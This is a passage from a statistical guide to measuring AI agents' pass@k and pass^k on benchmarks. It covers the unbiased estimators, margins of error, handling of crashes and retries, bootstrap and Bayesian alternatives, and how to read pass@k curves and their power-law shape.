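For a task with p = 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67. The standard deviation of the estimate, which measures its typical error, is 0.47 with five attempts, 0.29 with ten, 0.19 with twenty and 0.13 with forty. These figures support recording between 2k and 4k attempts, because the first extra attempts reduce the error a lot, while later reductions are smaller and take more attempts. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the error, so a benchmark of 500 tasks can use fewer attempts per task than one of 30.

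Li and colleagues recorded 20 attempts on each task, or 10,140 for each model. Twenty attempts per task are ample for pass@5 and reasonable for pass@10. Their pass@20 is less reliable for any one task, because a task with p = 0.05 has a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 20 attempts. If they repeated the experiment, many such tasks would switch from solved to unsolved or back. An evaluator who can't run more attempts per task should usually report a smaller k.

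Comparing agents may take more attempts than estimating pass@k for one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement in pass@1 on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per agent with typical noise, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that they would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent on a single task to detect the differences they saw in average quality.

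### Crashes and time-outs

Some attempts end without a pass or fail result. Suppose that out of 20 attempts, 8 succeed, 8 fail and 4 crash. The success rate is 0.40 if crashes count as failures and 0.50 if the evaluator drops them. Rerunning the crashed attempts until they finish also gives about 0.50, which is too high if the agent caused the crashes.

An agent's own choices often cause a crash. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others implemented the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Anthropic found that 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors under the strictest resource limits. Tripling the allowed resources cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts were going to fail anyway. Dropping those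 attempts would have inflated the score.

Li and colleagues count every system error as a failure, and the single-attempt protocol of *Embodied Playground* forbids replacing a failed or invalid attempt. These rules stop an evaluator from rerunning attempts until the score looks good, but a network outage can then count as the agent's failure. A fairer rule is to replace an attempt only when something outside the agent clearly caused the failure, such as a database that never started. Under this rule, an attempt that reaches its time limit or turn budget is a failure unless the model service was down at the time. The evaluator should write the rule down before seeing any results.

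The report should account for every attempt. In their first experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka state that they started 116 runs, of which 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score. The 13 runs without a score are 11% of the total, enough to change a comparison if most of them belong to one agent. It is also useful to save what each attempt produced. In a later experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka read the delivered code and found that 10 of 312 runs had broken the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

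### Hidden retries

Resending a request after a server error is harmless, because it doesn't give the agent a second chance at the task. But restarting the whole task after a failure and reporting only the final result inflates the score. If the agent's chance of success on a single try is p = 0.4 and the harness allows two restarts, the reported "pass@1" is 1 − 0.6^3 = 0.78, which is really pass@3. Five such attempts can contain fifteen tries, so the reported "pass@5" is really pass@15.

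Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the effect by telling the agent after each failure only that it had failed and should try again, up to five times. The success rate of Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 50.8% to 62.3%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the rate reached 72.7%. Neither of the higher rates is pass@1 or pass@6, because the retries weren't fresh starts, since the agent had been told that its earlier work had failed.

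Some products retry internally. A coding agent may write three patches, run the project's own tests on each and submit the one that passes. Those retries are part of the agent, so its success rate is a legitimate pass@1, although each attempt uses about as much compute as three single-patch attempts. Retries are a problem when they depend on the grader's verdict, which the agent won't have in real use. An evaluator can check for this by searching the trajectories for restarts that follow a failed grade.

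## Computing pass@k and its margin of error

The evaluator estimates pass@k for each task from two numbers: n, the number of recorded attempts, and c, the number that succeeded. Chen and colleagues published a formula that uses only these two numbers and is right on average. Substituting the observed rate c/n for the true rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average.

### Counting groups of attempts

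Suppose an agent succeeded in three of ten attempts and the evaluator wants its pass@5. If the evaluator had run only five attempts, they could have been any of the 252 possible groups of five from these ten. A group contains no success only if all five attempts come from the seven failures, which is true of 21 groups. The other 231 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252, or 0.917. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832.

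For the general formula, let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) groups of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no success, so:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) prove in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that this estimate is unbiased. Any k of the n attempts, chosen before they start, will all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. There are C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts, so the average number of groups with no success is C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k. This holds even though the groups overlap and aren't independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If c attempts succeed, there are C(n − c, k) groups with no success. Dividing that count by C(n, k) gives a fraction whose average is (1 − p)^k. The estimate is one minus this fraction, so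 its average is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true pass@k.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues multiply the estimate for each possible number of successes i by the probability of i successes, then add the results. C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), which leaves (1 − p)^k times a set of probabilities that sum to 1.

Pass^k has a matching formula, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. Here the evaluator counts the groups in which every attempt succeeded:

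estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The proof is the same with p in place of 1 − p. For the agent with three successes in ten, the estimated pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. Its estimated pass^5 is zero, because a group of five can't be all successes when there are only three.

The numbers in these formulas get very large. Chen and colleagues recorded 200 attempts per problem and went up to k = 100, and C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. They multiplied small factors instead. The function printed in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, multiplies (1 − k/i) over every i from n − c + 1 to n, then subtracts the product from 1. In the example, i runs from 8 to 10, and the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083. Subtracting it from 1 again gives 0.917. For pass^k, the evaluator can run the same function with n − c in place of c and subtract the result from 1.

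### Why the plug-in estimate is biased

The chance of drawing five failures from the ten attempts is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083. The plug-in estimate uses 7/10 all five times, as if each attempt were put back before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, so the estimate overstates the chance of drawing five failures.

To see the effect on the average, suppose an agent with p = 0.5 makes two attempts, and the evaluator uses them to estimate pass@2 and pass^2. The true values are 0.75 and 0.25.

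| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Plug-in pass@2 | Unbiased pass@2 | Plug-in pass^2 | Unbiased pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

For any k above 1 and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the plug-in estimate is on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. The curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so an agent that gets lucky in its recorded attempts gains less than an equally unlucky one loses. The curve of p^k gets steeper as p rises, so the lucky agent gains more than the unlucky one loses.

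The bias shrinks slowly as the number of attempts grows. Chen and colleagues found that it was still visible when n was more than five times k. For p = 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.760 with ten attempts and 0.818 with fifty. Two evaluators testing the same agent, one with ten attempts and the other with fifty, would therefore report scores nearly six points apart on average.

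### Eight successes in ten

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor guide to a single task. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated customers with different personalities. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. The agent's estimated pass^8 is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience.

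That reading takes the estimate too literally. If p is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%, which is also the plug-in estimate. But ten attempts are too few to estimate p precisely, and the chance would be 1.7% if p were 0.6 and 43% if p were 0.9. The table shows what each formula gives for an agent with p = 0.8.

| Successes in ten attempts | Probability | Unbiased pass^8 | Plug-in pass^8 |
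|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0.32 | 0 | 0.06 or less |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.168 | 0.287 |

The unbiased estimate is far too low about 62% of the time and far too high 11% of the time, and these errors average out to zero. Its typical error is 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the plug-in estimate, so the two are about equally accurate on this one task. Over a hundred tasks like this one, the unbiased estimate's errors mostly cancel, and its average is within about 0.03 of the true value. The plug-in average is still about 0.12 too high, because the plug-in estimate is biased upward on every task.

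Single-task figures are unstable, as Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment shows. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times with each of four personalities. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 depending on the personality. With 16 attempts, those are the values for 14 and 15 successes, so one extra success accounts for the whole difference. An evaluator reporting on a single task should give c out of n, and use pass^8 only with many more than eight attempts.

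### From tasks to a benchmark score

As with the true scores, the evaluator computes the estimate for each task first and then averages. Pooling the attempts would mix tasks within a group. If an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a flight change and none of five at a refund, the average pass@2 is 0.5, but pooling gives 0.78 because a pair with one successful flight change and one failed refund counts as a success.

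Tasks can have different numbers of attempts, as long as each has at least k. Five attempts, for example, aren't enough to estimate pass@10 without an extra assumption. The expected value of any estimate computed from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. When k is larger than n, the two can't be equal for every p, so no such estimate is unbiased. Estimating pass@k in that case requires a model of how p varies across tasks.

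Common code doesn't always stop an evaluator from computing pass@k with k larger than n, the number of attempts. The function in *HLS-Eval* returns 1 if fewer than k attempts failed, since every group of k must then include a success. This is correct as long as k is no larger than n. But if an agent fails all five of its attempts and someone asks for pass@10, the function still returns a perfect score, because five failures is fewer than ten. scorio, an open-source evaluation library, raises an error instead.

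The formula also produces a result when its inputs aren't counts of attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe this mistake in code that counts unit tests as attempts. Suppose one coding agent submits a program that passes four of its ten tests, and another submits one that passes two of five. The formula gives the first agent a pass@5 of 0.976 and the second 1.000, because the second program failed only three tests and any group of five must include a pass. But each agent made only one attempt, which failed, so the data support an estimate of pass@1 (zero here) but not of pass@5. The tests also aren't independent tries, since they all run on the same program and one bug can make several of them fail.

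Jiang and colleagues also measured the error on three simulated coding agents with eight attempts per task. The mistaken pass@5 scores were 0.96 to 0.98, and the correct ones were 0 to 0.125. The gap might be much smaller on a real leaderboard, because an attempt counted as a success only if it passed at least 95% of its tests, and the simulated agents rarely did. A small trial on real software also found a gap. The coding agent Claude Code tried five SWE-bench Verified tasks once each and passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one task. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k. The name could mislead readers, because an agent can score well while failing most of its attempts.

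### Two sources of error

A benchmark score is uncertain partly because the agent would have got different results on another set of attempts, and partly because another set of tasks would have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two for pass@1. With M tasks and n attempts on each:

variance of the score = (τ² + w/n) / M

Here τ² is the variance of p between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt's result. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the expression, but adding attempts reduces only the w/n part.

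In one simulated example, an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times, and each task has a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent succeeded in 48.25% of the 400 attempts. The standard error is 0.073, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 63%. Treating the attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025 and an interval of 43% to 53%. This standard error is nearly three times too small because repeated attempts at a task measure the success rate on that task more precisely but don't add new tasks to the sample.

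The formula also shows that extra attempts lower the standard error more when they go to new tasks than when they repeat the same ones. In this set-up τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6, so the expected standard error is 0.068, a little less than the simulated data gave. With 2,000 attempts instead of 400, running each of the same 20 tasks 100 times would lower the standard error only to 0.065. Running 100 tasks 20 times each would lower it to 0.030.

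An evaluator may care only about the tasks in the benchmark, for instance when a company tests an agent on the exact 20 procedures it will run. Then τ² drops out of the formula, and the standard error in the example is 0.020. The evaluator has to say whether the margin of error is for those 20 tasks, where the standard error is 0.020, or for other tasks like them, where it is 0.073. The formula for other tasks also assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of them. If its designers picked unusually hard cases, extra attempts won't correct for that.

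The simplest way to get a standard error for pass@k is to compute the estimate for each task, take the standard deviation of those estimates across tasks, and divide by the square root of M. The result includes both variation across tasks and variation across repeated attempts at the same task, because chance differences in each task's attempts widen the spread of the estimates. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses this method but describes the result as variation across problems, as opposed to variation across repeated answers to one problem.

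For a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator needs the variance that comes from the attempts alone. Milletarì and Kundu derive it exactly. With q = 1 − p, the variance of the pass@k estimate on one task is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

[C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k))

The part in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts share exactly r attempts. Two such groups contain only 2k − r different attempts, so they both fail completely more often than two separate groups would. When n is close to k, the groups overlap heavily and tend to agree. The estimate is then very unstable because it rests on less independent evidence than the number of groups suggests. Replacing q with p gives the variance for pass^k. The standard error for the benchmark is the square root of the sum of all the task variances, divided by M.

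An evaluator doesn't know p beforehand, so Fang and colleagues use the p that makes the variance largest. With ten attempts and k = 5, the standard deviation on one task is at most about 0.33. The margin of error from the attempts alone is therefore at most 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and 11.7 points on one of 30. Actual margins are usually smaller, because many tasks have a p near 0 or 1.

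### Resampling tasks and comparing two agents

Evaluators often prefer to get the margin of error from the bootstrap, a resampling method that needs no variance formula. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, a program draws 100 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the pass@k estimates of the drawn tasks and repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times. The range covered by the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

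The program has to keep all of a task's attempts together when it resamples. If it draws individual attempts from the whole benchmark, it repeats the pooling error. If it draws attempts within each task, again with replacement, the interval is centered around a biased score. For the agent with three successes in ten, every redrawn attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, so the recomputed pass@5 averages 0.832, the plug-in value, instead of 0.917.

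*Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared agents on Terminal-Bench by resampling whole tasks. It weighted each task equally because the number of attempts per task varied widely, and the most-repeated tasks would otherwise have dominated the score. The top two agents were statistically tied. The post also corrected for the number of comparisons, because a leaderboard with dozens of agents contains hundreds of pairs, and some will differ by chance.

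Two agents are easier to compare if both have tried the same tasks, because you can use the difference between their scores on each task. Suppose agent A has pass@5 scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on five tasks, and agent B has 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. B scores 0.1 higher on four tasks and the same on the other, so its average lead is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02. If you instead treated the averages, 0.50 and 0.58, as independent results, each would have a standard error of 0.14. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.20, and B's lead would look like noise.

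Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. A real comparison needs far more than five tasks, and its differences will usually vary more from task to task. To resample in pairs, the program draws a task and takes both agents' results on it. Only the tasks need pairing, because A's third attempt at a task has no connection to B's third attempt.

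Small benchmarks remain a problem for every method. With a few dozen tasks, both the standard formula and resampling tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Even accurate intervals can be too wide to be very useful. Tironi and colleagues projected pass@60 from five attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 maths contest, and their 95% intervals were 25 points wide on average. Groups of closely related tasks make the problem worse. If a benchmark has ten versions of the same refund request, the program should draw all ten together when it resamples.

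### The Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a prior, which is the plausibility the evaluator assigns to each possible value of p before any attempts. The default is a uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The attempts then shift plausibility towards values that fit the results. After c successes in n attempts, the average value of p, weighted by plausibility, is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

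The evaluator computes pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the updated distribution. For three successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The same research group's scorio library does the calculation for a whole benchmark. Because the distribution never shrinks to a single point, the estimate has some uncertainty even when every attempt had the same result.

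The uniform prior seriously inflates pass@k on hard benchmarks, where many tasks are out of the agent's reach. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, the prior still gives success some probability, and the Bayesian pass@5 is 5/16, or 0.31. An agent that could solve none of the benchmark's tasks would therefore get a pass@5 of 31%. Tironi and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the prior to the results across the whole benchmark, but they still recommend the ordinary unbiased formula whenever n is at least k.

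Hariri and colleagues mainly propose ranking models by the Bayesian average of p instead of pass@k. When all models have the same number of attempts, this gives the same order as pass@1. They compared the methods on maths contests with 80 attempts per question. For one contest, the Bayesian ranking of 11 models settled after an average of 44 attempts per question, while the best of the pass@k rankings took about 70. The comparison favours their method, though, because every method had to reach the ranking given by pass@1 over all 80 attempts. A pass@8 ranking may differ from that one because pass@8 measures something else. Hariri and colleagues also objected that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since supplied one.

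Their evidence on how many attempts it takes to tell two similar models apart is more useful. They simulated two models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts at each question, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% took 199 attempts per question.

The paper offers two rules for ranking two real models, and they can disagree. The first declares no winner if the models' 95% intervals overlap. The second divides the difference between the scores by its combined standard deviation and accepts the ranking with 95% confidence if the result is at least 1.645. If both models have a standard deviation of 1 point and their scores are 3 points apart, the intervals overlap, but the second rule gives 98% confidence in the order. The second rule is better because it tests the difference itself, but it covers only the questions in the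 benchmark. Like the 0.020 in the Microsoft example, its standard deviation leaves out the variation between tasks, so a claim about new tasks needs the larger margin.

### When every attempt fails

For a single task, the evaluator can put an interval around p and convert its endpoints to pass@k. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, an agent succeeded in three of eight attempts. A Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works with small samples, runs from 0.14 to 0.69. Putting those values into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives a pass@5 between 0.53 and nearly 1.

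When there are no successes, the usual standard error doesn't work. Milletarì and Kundu point out that calculating it from c/n gives zero, even though n failures don't prove that p is zero. It is better to calculate the largest p that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing n failures in a row. This p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

| Attempts, all failed | Largest plausible p | 3/n |
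|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

If an agent fails a task in all twenty attempts, its estimated pass@20 is zero, but its true success rate p could plausibly be as high as 0.14. At that rate, the agent would solve the task at least once in 95% of new sets of twenty attempts. Most tasks that an agent fails twenty times have a lower p, so 0.14 is useful as an upper bound for any one of these tasks but is a poor estimate of their average p.

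The same calculation applies to a perfect record. After twenty successes in twenty attempts, the estimated pass^20 is 1, but p could be as low as 0.86. If it were, the chance that the next twenty attempts all succeed would be only 5%.

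## Reading one agent's pass@k curve

An evaluator who has recorded twenty attempts on every task can use them to compute pass@k for every k from 1 to 20 and plot the results against k. How fast the curve rises from pass@1 depends on how the success rate p varies from task to task, which pass@1 doesn't show.

### Three agents with the same pass@1

Three hypothetical agents each have a pass@1 of 50%. Even has a success rate of p = 0.5 on every task. Split has p = 1 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the other half. Spread's success rates follow a U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, with p below 0.1 on about a fifth of the tasks, above 0.9 on another fifth, and in between on the rest.

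| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@5 | Pass@20 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9999% | 3.1% |
| Split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread | 50% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 87.5% | 24.6% |

For Spread, the average of (1 − p)^5 over the distribution is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 = 0.246, so its pass@5 is 0.754. The distribution is symmetrical, so the average of p^5 is also 0.246.

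All three agents fail half of their attempts, but Even fails equally often on every task, while Split fails only on tasks it can't do. The curve therefore shows how success is spread across the tasks.

Even and Split are also the two extremes. For a given pass@1, the highest possible pass@k is Even's, 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, where all tasks are equally hard. Any variation in p across tasks raises the average of (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, and so lowers pass@k. The lowest possible pass@k is Split's, which equals pass@1. A real agent's position between these limits shows how unequal the tasks are for it.

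In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents made four attempts at each of 250 software security repairs. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time, 44 some of the time and 68 never, a pattern much closer to Split than to Even. Its pass@4 was 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 was within three percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's, but its pass@4 was 79.2% because it solved 132 tasks every time and 66 some of the time.

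Counts like these exaggerate the spread a little because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, tasks with identical success rates can still have different results after a few attempts. Purely by luck, Even would solve one task in sixteen on all four attempts and another one in sixteen on none. The spread also depends on the choice of tasks, so adding fifty easy tasks to a benchmark changes an agent's curve even if the agent stays the same.

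### What the curve says about ARPO

The search agent that Dong and colleagues trained with ARPO had a pass@1 of 43.7% on GAIA. If all the questions were equally hard for it, its pass@5 would be 1 − 0.563^5, or about 94%, but the reported figure is 61.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, its pass@1 was 10.0%, which would give a pass@5 of 41% if the questions were equally hard, but the reported figure is 24.0%. The gap on GAIA is far too large to be noise, even with only 103 questions. The agent's failures must be concentrated on questions that it seldom or never answers correctly.

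The two scores don't settle whether it's seldom or never, though. Here are two invented agents that both match ARPO's pass@1 and pass@5 on GAIA:

| Success rates | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 | Pass@20 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.71 on 61% of questions, 0 on the rest | 43.7% | 60% | 61.2% | 61% | 11% |
| 1 on 36% of questions, 0.2 on 37%, 0 on the rest | 43.7% | 54% | 61.2% | 73% | 36% |

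One agent's score would stop rising after five attempts, while the other's would rise another 12 points by the twentieth. The agents also differ greatly in how often they succeed five times in a row. A reader who also has pass@3 can begin to tell them apart. Knowing how many questions the agent solved zero, one, two, three, four and five times is even better, because every score up to k = 5 can be computed from those six counts.

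### Start and slope

A second attempt raises the score only when the first fails and the second succeeds. On a task with success rate p, the chance of that is p(1 − p). The step from pass@1 to pass@2 is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which is also the run-to-run variance w in the formula for the margin of error. This step can be at most 25 points, which is what Even gains. Spread gains 12.5 points and Split gains none. A steep start to the curve therefore means the agent often gets different results on the same task.

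More generally, attempt number k + 1 adds the average of p(1 − p)^k. This is never negative, so no true curve falls, and it shrinks as k grows, so every curve that rises is steepest at the start. A rise alone is therefore not a finding. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates this with dice. If rolling a six counts as success, a die has a pass@10 of 83%. A twenty-sided die that succeeds on one face has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it fails on 95% of rolls.

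The size of the rise in pass@k is more informative than Brooker's title suggests, because a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If all the tasks were equally difficult for the agent, its pass@k would follow the equal-difficulty curve, but real agents' results are usually well below that curve.

The slope at a particular k mostly reflects tasks with p close to 1/k. For a given k, p(1 − p)^k is largest when p is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for the fifth attempt and 0.01 for the hundredth. Tasks with a much higher p have probably had a success already, and tasks with a much lower p are unlikely to have one soon. If the curve is still climbing noticeably at k = 100, there must be a good number of tasks that the agent solves about once in a hundred attempts.

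*Blind Spots* (2026) gives pass@k curves for agents on command-line tasks, with 32 attempts at each task. On one of its two benchmarks, the small model Tmax-9B rose from 55.1% at pass@1 to 84.0% at pass@32, a gain of 28.9 points. The stronger GLM-5.2 rose from 72.8% to 92.0%, a gain of 19.2 points. Although GLM-5.2 gained fewer points, it had only 27.2 left to gain, and the extra attempts removed a larger share of its pass@1 failures (71%, compared with 64% for Tmax-9B).

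The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how the curve looks. Papers with large values of k usually plot k on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Spread's curve looks almost flat after k = 20 on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it is visibly still rising towards 94.4% at k = 100.

### Plateaus

A curve levels off when the tasks still unsolved have success rates (p) far below 1/k. Some may have p = 0 and others p = 0.001, and twenty attempts are too few to distinguish them. A task with p = 0.001 adds only 0.02 to the pass@20 total but 0.63 to the pass@1,000 total.

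You can test a plateau by running more attempts on only the unsolved tasks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 100 more attempts at each of ten hard maths problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 earlier runs. None of the 1,000 new attempts succeeded. By the 3/n bound, the average success rate on those ten problems was probably no more than about 0.3%. That's good evidence of a plateau for GPT-5, at least for the next hundred or so attempts.

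A plateau in one agent's pass@k curve is much weaker evidence about what later models can solve. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten extra runs on the benchmark's hardest tier gave GPT-5.4 a pass@10 of 38%, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. Training can also move an agent's plateau. Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current agent, and neither predicts nor limits what it could do after more training.

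Results from older models show how much a plateau depends on the kind of task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem. None of the eight Pythia models they tested solved any competitive programming problems, so those curves are flat at zero. Brown and colleagues suggest the models had seen too little code in training. On the maths benchmark MATH, however, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%.

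A flaw in the benchmark can also cause a plateau. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell short of 100% on a set of school maths problems because the answer key had one wrong answer. Before concluding that an agent can't do the last few tasks, an evaluator should check that those tasks are possible.

### The right end

When k equals n, the only possible group of k attempts contains all of them, so pass@k counts the tasks that the agent solved at least once. A task solved in one of twenty attempts counts as much as a task solved in all twenty.

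In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, agents made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once, for a pass@8 of 76%, but solved none of them all eight times. Claude Opus had a lower pass@8 of 68%, or 17 tasks, but it solved six of them every time, and its estimated pass^2 was 33% compared with Gemini's 24%. With 25 tasks, a single lucky success on a task the agent otherwise failed raises pass@8 by four points.

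Tasks with exactly one success are worth checking separately. Such a task contributes k/n to the pass@k total, which for n = 20 rises linearly from 1/20 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 20. If the grader passed that one attempt by mistake, the total is too high by a whole task at k = 20 but by only 1/20 of a task at k = 1.

Tasks solved exactly once also determine the last step of the curve, from pass@(n − 1) to pass@n. A task with two or more successes already counts fully at k = n − 1, and a task with none never counts. The last step therefore equals the number of tasks solved exactly once, divided by n times the total number of tasks. If an agent makes twenty attempts at each of 100 tasks and solves five of them exactly once, the last step is 5 / (20 × 100), or 0.25 percentage points. Each further attempt adds less on average than the one before, so twenty more attempts should add no more than about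 five points. This limit is rough because the number of tasks solved exactly once is itself subject to chance.

### Why the curve often follows a power law

Brown and colleagues tested one multi-turn agent, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with tools for searching and editing code, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The agent made 250 separate attempts at each issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If all the issues had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 58% with five attempts.

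Slow growth of this kind turned up across most of their models and tasks, and they found that a simple formula often described it:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to each curve. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved. The formula is a power law, so each doubling of k multiplies the left side by the same factor, 2^(−b). One exception was the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal maths proofs, which clearly departed from the formula.

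The pattern is surprising at first because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Even's share of unsolved tasks falls this way across a whole benchmark, from 3.1% after five attempts to about one in a million after twenty. Spread's share falls from 24.6% to 12.5% over the same range, and it takes 80 attempts to reach 6.3%. Each halving takes four times as many attempts, which is a power law with b = 0.5.

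The cause is the large number of tasks with very small p. After k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and probably hasn't solved those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that share is 1/k, and doubling the attempts halves it. More of Spread's tasks have p near zero, so its unsolved share shrinks more slowly.

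Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, made this exact. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is C × p^(b − 1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, b is simply α. For Spread, C is 1/π and Γ(0.5) is √π, so the formula gives an unsolved share of about 1/√(πk). At k = 20, that is 12.6%, against a true value of 12.5%. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies that small success rates are distributed in this way.

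They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law. The distribution of p over the problems had the concentration near zero that the explanation requires. So the curve can be slow just because some problems are much harder for the model than others, even if the model doesn't learn from earlier attempts or become less effective in later ones.

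The exponent depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, because p does. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses this in a simplified linear model, where training changes the group of very hard cases and therefore how failures fall as k grows. A benchmark with a finite number of tasks also can't follow a power law forever. Once k is well above 1/p for the hardest solvable task, the expected share of solvable tasks still unsolved falls exponentially, and the failure rate levels off at the share of tasks with p = 0.

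### Beyond the recorded attempts

An evaluator with twenty attempts per task may want to know pass@1,000. The most common method has been to fit a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this can predict success rates above 100%. One reason is that all the points on a curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The early part of the curve can also mislead, because fast initial improvement from many moderately hard tasks can hide a small group of very hard ones until k is large.

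Their alternative models the tasks instead of the curve. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. It also gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This puts more attempts on hard tasks, because pass@1,000 depends on whether a hard task has p = 0.01 or 0.0001 but hardly changes if an easy one has p = 0.25 or 0.75.

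Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on maths and programming problems with 10,000 attempts each. Its predictions up to k = 1,000 were generally closer to the measured values than those of earlier methods. Only the simulations clearly separated the benefit of the extra attempts on hard tasks from the benefit of the better fit.

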